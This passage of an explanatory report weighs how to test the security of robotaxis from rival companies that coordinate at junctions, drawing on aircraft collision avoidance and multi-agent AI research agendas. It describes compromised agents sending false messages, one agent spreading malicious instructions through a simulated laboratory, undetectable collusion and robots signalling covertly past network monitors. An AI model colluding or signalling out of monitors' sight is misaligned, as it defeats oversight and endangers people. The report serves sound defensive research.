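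The regulation under the 1958 treaty is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) object. Regulators are also discussing parts of the system outside the car. In April 2026, a task force on cyber security considered proposals on the remote operation of automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The data that vehicles must record could also help investigators, though they would need both companies' records to investigate a standoff between two companies' cars.

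### How aircraft avoid one another

Aviation regulators went further and standardised the interaction itself. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their distance, altitude and closing speed. If a collision seems possible within about half a minute or less, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, their units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher radio address switches. The fixed difference in addresses breaks the tie, as a rule favouring eastbound traffic would in the narrow passage.

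On 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS told the pilots of a Russian passenger jet to climb and the pilots of a cargo jet to descend. But an air traffic controller, unaware of this advice, had just told the Russian crew to descend. Both aircraft descended because the Russian crew followed the controller while the cargo crew followed TCAS. The two TCAS units had given compatible advice, so a test of the units alone would have found no fault. A claim about the safety of the whole system had to include the controller and a rule about whom to obey. International rules now clearly tell pilots to follow TCAS if it contradicts the controller, and a later version of TCAS is better at reversing its advice when the other aircraft doesn't respond as expected.

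Engineers designed a successor, ACAS X, with logic that is easier to analyse. They assigned penalties to near collisions and unnecessary alarms, modelled how aircraft move, and had a computer calculate the best advice for each situation in advance. In 2015, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published a machine-checked proof of the conditions under which such advice is safe, given certain assumptions about the aircraft's movements. They compared these conditions with the advice of a version then in development and found situations where the two conflicted. The proof was useful partly because these conflicts showed engineers where to look.

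None of this work protected TCAS against forged radio signals, because the system doesn't verify who sent a reply. In January 2025, the American cyber security agency CISA warned that an attacker could make nonexistent aircraft appear on TCAS displays and trigger false instructions to climb or descend. A second weakness could let an attacker disable the system's climb and descend instructions by imitating a ground station. Researchers had demonstrated the attacks in a laboratory, but CISA considered them unlikely elsewhere because they require very specific conditions. Upgrading to ACAS X or a newer radio unit fixes the second weakness, but CISA had no remedy for the false aircraft.

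Since the Überlingen collision, pilots have had good reason to obey TCAS even when a controller disagrees, which makes such a forgery more powerful. A city that standardised crossing orders would similarly have to decide whether cars must obey the shared system or may refuse. But a car can usually stop and check the junction with its own sensors, while an airliner can't stop and its pilots may be unable to see the other aircraft in cloud.

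## What research is still needed to judge whether such systems can be made secure?

Researchers have simulated cars that send false messages, driven lines of cars on cruise control, and proved theorems about systems in which most participants are honest. But a city deciding whether to trust robotaxis on its streets needs to know how rival companies' real cars behave together when some of them send false messages. Several recent research agendas list this kind of evidence as a need, though mostly for software agents.

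### What the agendas ask for

Hammond and colleagues want developers to test advanced AI agents together instead of in isolation, and to learn from fields that already regulate interacting machines, such as finance. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading contributed to the fall, and a temporary trading halt interrupted it. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar enforced pauses for other systems, and rules on whether companies may update their systems at the same time.

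Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who revised their agenda in April 2026, focus on deliberate attackers and look for ways to limit harm in advance, contain a compromise and trace it to its source. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research, has a much shorter call for proposals. One of its questions is how well cooperation survives when somebody adds a few malicious agents to a group. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) reports on a workshop held by the funder Schmidt Sciences, the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks, and lists dozens of tasks, from tamper-proof logs to a shared test environment.

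| Agenda | Agents it has in mind | What applies to cars |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Advanced AI agents of any kind | Most of it, including joint tests, pauses and liability |
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Agents built on large AI models | Containment, tracing and governance, and a short section on robots |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Advanced, interacting AI systems | The questions, though the call doesn't mention vehicles |
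| Nichols and colleagues | Agents that contain a language model | Safe failure, recovery, logs and incident sharing |

All four call for research on how groups of agents behave under attack, but their conclusions are not independent. Schroeder de Witt co-authored the report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published, and Nichols and colleagues thank him for his advice. The foundation and Schmidt Sciences also supported his research agenda. *Expert Survey* (2025) lists the same question about a few malicious agents among its research priorities.

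The two research agendas differ on how to analyse a group of systems and how to address collusion. The workshop report by Nichols and colleagues proposes examining each component and each connection, which lets engineers reuse existing security models for the ordinary parts. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. The workshop report recommends looking for collusion with established methods of correlating data from many computers, whereas Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that some collusion is undetectable and that its effects need to be limited.

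Vehicles don't fit neatly into either the workshop report or the work of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. The workshop's definition of an AI agent excludes a robotaxi without a language model, and the report mentions a car only as one place where an agent might operate. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues do discuss robots, and warn that one vehicle's false satellite position can corrupt a position estimate shared by a whole group. They also warn that compromised robots could signal to each other through movement or sound, which network monitoring would miss.

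### Does this need a new field?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that cryptography, network science, game theory and other disciplines each cover only part of the problem. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) likewise holds that the risks of interaction can't be reduced to weaknesses in single agents. For the same reason, Imani and Lan want engineers to guarantee the behavior of a whole team of drones as well as that of each drone.

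The opposing view comes mainly from people who study distributed systems, in which computers work together over a network. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) writes that he has spent his career on how independent processes coordinate when some of them fail, and that AI agents now face the same problem. His tool Filibuster feeds programs time-outs and unexpected responses so that developers can find bugs before release. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, he accepts that language models make errors of meaning that ordinary computers don't, but he would adapt the existing tools instead of starting again.

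A blog post by kirancodes, *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, goes further and argues that even much smarter models won't remove the problem. According to daily.dev's summary, the post relies on mathematical limits that hold however intelligent the participants are, such as the rule that fewer than a third of them may be faulty. These limits do hold, but they only concern reaching agreement through messages. A car can also look at the junction and stop, so the theorems don't show how much harm would follow if the cars failed to agree.

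In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) draw on design principles from computer security, some of which have lasted five decades. Two of them support road safeguards already described. Least privilege means giving each component only the powers it needs, which is a reason to limit what a roadside unit can order. Complete mediation means checking every request, even if the last thousand were harmless, and is a reason to give each car a veto.

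For cars that exchange messages in a fixed format, past work suggests that existing disciplines can find the threats that arise from interaction, without a separate field. Lamport and colleagues in 1982 analysed participants that send false messages. Dadras and colleagues showed in 2015 how one member can wreck a platoon, and Chen and colleagues showed in 2018 how one parked car can jam a traffic signal.

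The case for new methods is stronger when cars learn their behaviour or negotiate in ordinary language. Filibuster's approach could reveal that a car freezes when a message arrives late, but it probably wouldn't find a plausible sentence an attacker designed to mislead a particular model. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes the unpredictability of language models as a major gap between distributed systems and groups of AI agents, but recommends closing as much of that gap as possible with ordinary, predictable software around the models.

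An experiment could help settle whether the security of interacting autonomous systems needs a separate field. Two teams would get the same budget and cars from the same three companies. One team would use established vehicle-security methods, and the other would train groups of attackers against the cars as they interact. The argument for a separate field would be much stronger if the second team found serious harms that the first had missed in several sets of cars.

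### Questions with measurable answers

| Question | What to measure | Result that would count against security |
|---|---|---|
| How does harm grow with the share of compromised cars? | Collisions and waiting times as the number of liars rises | One more liar multiplies the harm |
| Do cars from different makers coordinate as well as cars from one? | Standoffs and hard braking in mixed and single-maker groups | Mixed groups do clearly worse |
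| How fast does a compromise spread? | Doubling time, and time until the company stops it | More than 1% of the fleet is compromised first |
| Do defences work against attackers who know them? | Harm before and after the attacker studies the defence | Most of the protection disappears |
| Can investigators trace harm to its source? | Share of planted faults they trace correctly | They often blame honest cars |
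| How does a city recover from a fleet-wide stop? | Time until an ambulance can reach every district | Some districts stay cut off for longer than the city's limit |

Trials that mix cars from different makers need to be repeated often. Four cars from three companies can form 15 different mixtures, three of which have a single maker. If each company updates its software every 30 days, and the updates fall on different dates, a new combination of software versions appears every ten days on average. Testers could try every new combination in simulation and test a few on a track.

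For a compromise that spreads from car to car, the useful result is how long the company has to react. If the number of compromised cars starts at one and doubles every *d* minutes, it reaches *M* after *d* log₂ *M* minutes. A company with 4,000 cars that wants to keep the number below 40 has 53 minutes if the doubling time is ten minutes, and 27 minutes if it is five. Researchers could measure the doubling time by letting a harmless marker spread among radio units in a shielded room.

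Researchers should also measure how much containing an attack reduces the agents' helpfulness. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment in which seven AI agents ran a simulated chemical laboratory and one of them spread malicious instructions. Without a defence, the laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7% of runs. This rose to 90% when the agents' memories contained invented examples of refusing such instructions and warning the others. The agents still accepted about 87% of unusual but harmless requests, so the defence didn't make them noticeably less helpful. But the percentages are consistent with as few as 30 runs per condition, in which case the defence would have prevented only four more explosions.

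Few researchers test defences against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who has studied the defence. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies of AI agents and looked closely at 22 that attacked agents and published materials such as code. Most of the evidence came from single agents, and few of the 22 tested defences against adaptive attackers. A fair test would give the attacker the defence's code and a fixed number of simulated attempts, say 100,000. The defenders could then improve the defence once, and the attacker would try again, because a defence that stops one attack may fail against the next.

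Harm is difficult to trace when several cars contribute to it. Suppose a crash happens only if car A reports a false gap and either B or C confirms it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues mention the Shapley value as one way to divide responsibility. To calculate it, investigators add the cars one at a time in every possible order and count how often each one completes a group that would cause the crash. A does so in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so A gets two-thirds of the blame and the others a sixth each. But investigators must know what would have happened without each car, and cars that send false reports will try to hide that. Experimenters could plant a fault, give investigators only the cars' records, and see which cars they blame.

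Recovery after a fleet-wide stop also has to be safe. Nichols and colleagues call for agents that enter a known safe state when they fail, and that owners can repair or discard after a compromise. A company under pressure to clear the streets might restart cars that still contain the attacker's software. A recovery exercise should record how many cars restarted with the fault still present and how long the roads stayed blocked.

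### A junction trial with ten cars

The first question in the table deserves a full trial, because its answer affects how much the other defences have to achieve. The trial would adapt the earlier security claim to the junction: false messages from up to a quarter of the cars present can't make an honest car crash, or wait more than five minutes when it could safely go. With ten cars, the claim covers one or two sending false messages. A trial with three would go beyond the claim, but it would show what happens at the theoretical limit, because under the rule *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, ten is the smallest group that can tolerate three.

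Three companies would supply four, three and three cars, which would repeatedly cross a four-way junction without traffic lights for 20 minutes per run. A computer would choose the compromised cars at random and would not reveal to the others how many there were. One attacker would control all the compromised cars, know every company's software and the defence, and practise beforehand in the simulator. The compromised cars would drive normally but send false messages, so that any extra harm would come from the messages.

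| Condition | Compromised cars | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0 | How well the cars manage with their own sensors |
| Messages without a defence | 0, 1, 2, 3 | What the lies can do |
| Messages with a defence | 0, 1, 2, 3 | What the defence prevents, and what it costs when nobody lies |
| Messages with a defence, but some cars silent | 1, 2, 3 (silent instead of lying) | The effect of missing messages as opposed to false ones |

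Testers would run each of these 12 conditions once with a clear view and once with parked vans hiding the crossing road, since a car with a clear view hardly needs messages. The main measures would be collisions and waits of more than five minutes. Testers would also record ordinary waiting times, hard braking, encounters in which two cars come within 1.5 seconds of colliding, how long the defence takes to exclude a car that sends false messages, and how many cars it excludes by mistake.

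The simulation would come first, with 3,000 runs for each of the 24 combinations. If a combination produces no collisions, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about one per 1,000 runs. The full set of 72,000 runs would simulate 24,000 hours of traffic, which 240 computers running in real time could finish in about four days.

The track can't match this. Running the defended condition with zero to three liars, plus the condition without messages, 30 times each with the vans in place would take 50 hours of driving. Even if a condition's 30 runs produced no collisions, the upper bound on its collision rate would still be about 10%. The track tests would instead check whether the simulator correctly predicts waits and close encounters, so the testers would publish the simulator's predictions before the tests began. The cars would drive slowly, with people on board who could brake, and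 a separate radio link could stop them all.

The testers would also have to decide in advance what counts as failure. If the defence is on and one or two participants send false messages, a single collision or five-minute wait caused by those messages would refute the claim. To check whether the false messages caused the harm, testers could rerun the same situation 100 times with true messages and slightly different timing. If the harm was just as common in these runs, the false messages probably didn't cause it.

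The system would also fail, even without a crash, if two cars sending false messages made the other cars wait longer, despite the defence, than they would with no messages at all. The other cars would then be better off with their radios switched off whenever two such cars were likely to be present.

The trial should test whether the harm jumps suddenly when a third car sends false messages. If one, two and three such cars added two, four and six seconds to the average wait, the harm would grow in proportion to their number. If the third raised the added wait to 60 seconds, an attacker who controlled two cars would have a strong reason to get a third.

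The results could then help a city estimate its own risk. Suppose an attacker has compromised a random 5% of the city's cars. The chance that exactly *k* of the ten cars at a junction are compromised is

C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10−*k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cars out of ten. More than three are compromised in only about 0.1% of meetings, so the trial would cover nearly all of them. At 20% the figure is about 12%, and the trial would say little about the worst cases. An attacker who can send compromised cars to the same junction could exceed three liars even with a much smaller share of the city's cars.

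If the attack did not disprove the claim, that would show only that this attacker failed at this junction. The organisers could then offer a reward to outsiders who find a better attack in the simulator, as software companies do for bugs.

### Software, data and responsibility

The trial requires rival companies to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder joint tests of AI agents and suggest that governments could help organise them. Each company could bring a sealed car to the track tests, since testers would need to observe only its messages and movements. But the simulated attacker has to be trained against the real software. An independent laboratory could run that software on locked computers and publish only the results, though companies would have to trust the laboratory's security.

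Companies also share little about what goes wrong. Nichols and colleagues note that companies have little incentive and no duty to report attacks on AI systems, and propose an independent international body to collect reports. Requiring companies to report can make a big difference. Waymo disclosed 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut after a regulator asked for details, while Baidu had still not explained the Wuhan stoppage five months later. After every incident involving cars from two companies, a regulator could require a similar report with both companies' records attached.

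Nobody is responsible for the whole street, and companies may not take on that responsibility voluntarily. Suppose a monitoring system for the junction costs 3 million dollars and saves each of the three companies 2 million. The total savings are 6 million, but no company would pay for the system alone because it would cost more than that company saves. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues expect similar underinvestment in the security of AI agents generally. They also point out that one careless participant can undo everyone else's work, and that developers, operators and regulators each see only part of the system.

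Liability law could give companies a reason to act. Hammond and colleagues mention joint and several liability, under which an injured person can claim the full amount from any responsible company, which then has to recover the other companies' shares from them. The victim would not have to prove how two cars' software interacted, but the companies would still need evidence to divide the damages among themselves.

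Alternatively, a city could make one authority responsible for the junction and give it power to demand tests and exclude unsafe fleets. The authority should be independent of the three companies, because a company that controlled access to the street could shut out its competitors.

### Publishing attacks

A trial like this would produce working attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on groups of language-model agents, warns that organising knowledge of attacks can help attackers as well as defenders. It therefore describes assumptions, paths and defences but leaves out step-by-step procedures. It also cautions that a weakness found in a laboratory may not be common in real systems.

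Secrecy also has a drawback, because it stops other researchers from checking an attack. Baek and colleagues could do their closer analysis only on studies that had published some of their materials. Researchers running the junction trial could publish their measurements and general findings immediately, give the attack code to approved laboratories, and let companies repair their cars before releasing anything more. The delay should have a fixed limit, or a company could keep a weakness secret by never repairing it.

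### Who might pay

Related work does get funding, but mostly in software and defence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues thank Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, OpenAI and the Foresight Institute, as well as the two funders behind the other agendas. Imani and Lan's work on teams of drones has support from the US National Science Foundation, the Army, the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

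Some government programmes now cover interacting agents. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST has an initiative that includes research on how AI agents prove their identity, and is drafting security controls that cover multi-agent uses. In January 2026, Singapore published a framework for AI agents that identifies risks such as errors spreading from one agent to another. These programmes concern software agents, but reliable identities would also make it harder for one car to pose as several.

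The Cooperative AI Foundation says it is unlikely to fund work that has significant commercial value or that companies would probably do anyway. This would rule out most work on securing a single company's cars. A trial of three rivals' cars is a better fit, since no single company has much reason to pay for it alone. But the foundation's call doesn't mention vehicles, and a track with ten robotaxis would cost far more than a study of software agents. A city could reduce the cost by requiring companies to lend cars and staff as a condition of their licences. The public or a foundation would then pay for the track, the simulator and the independent laboratory.
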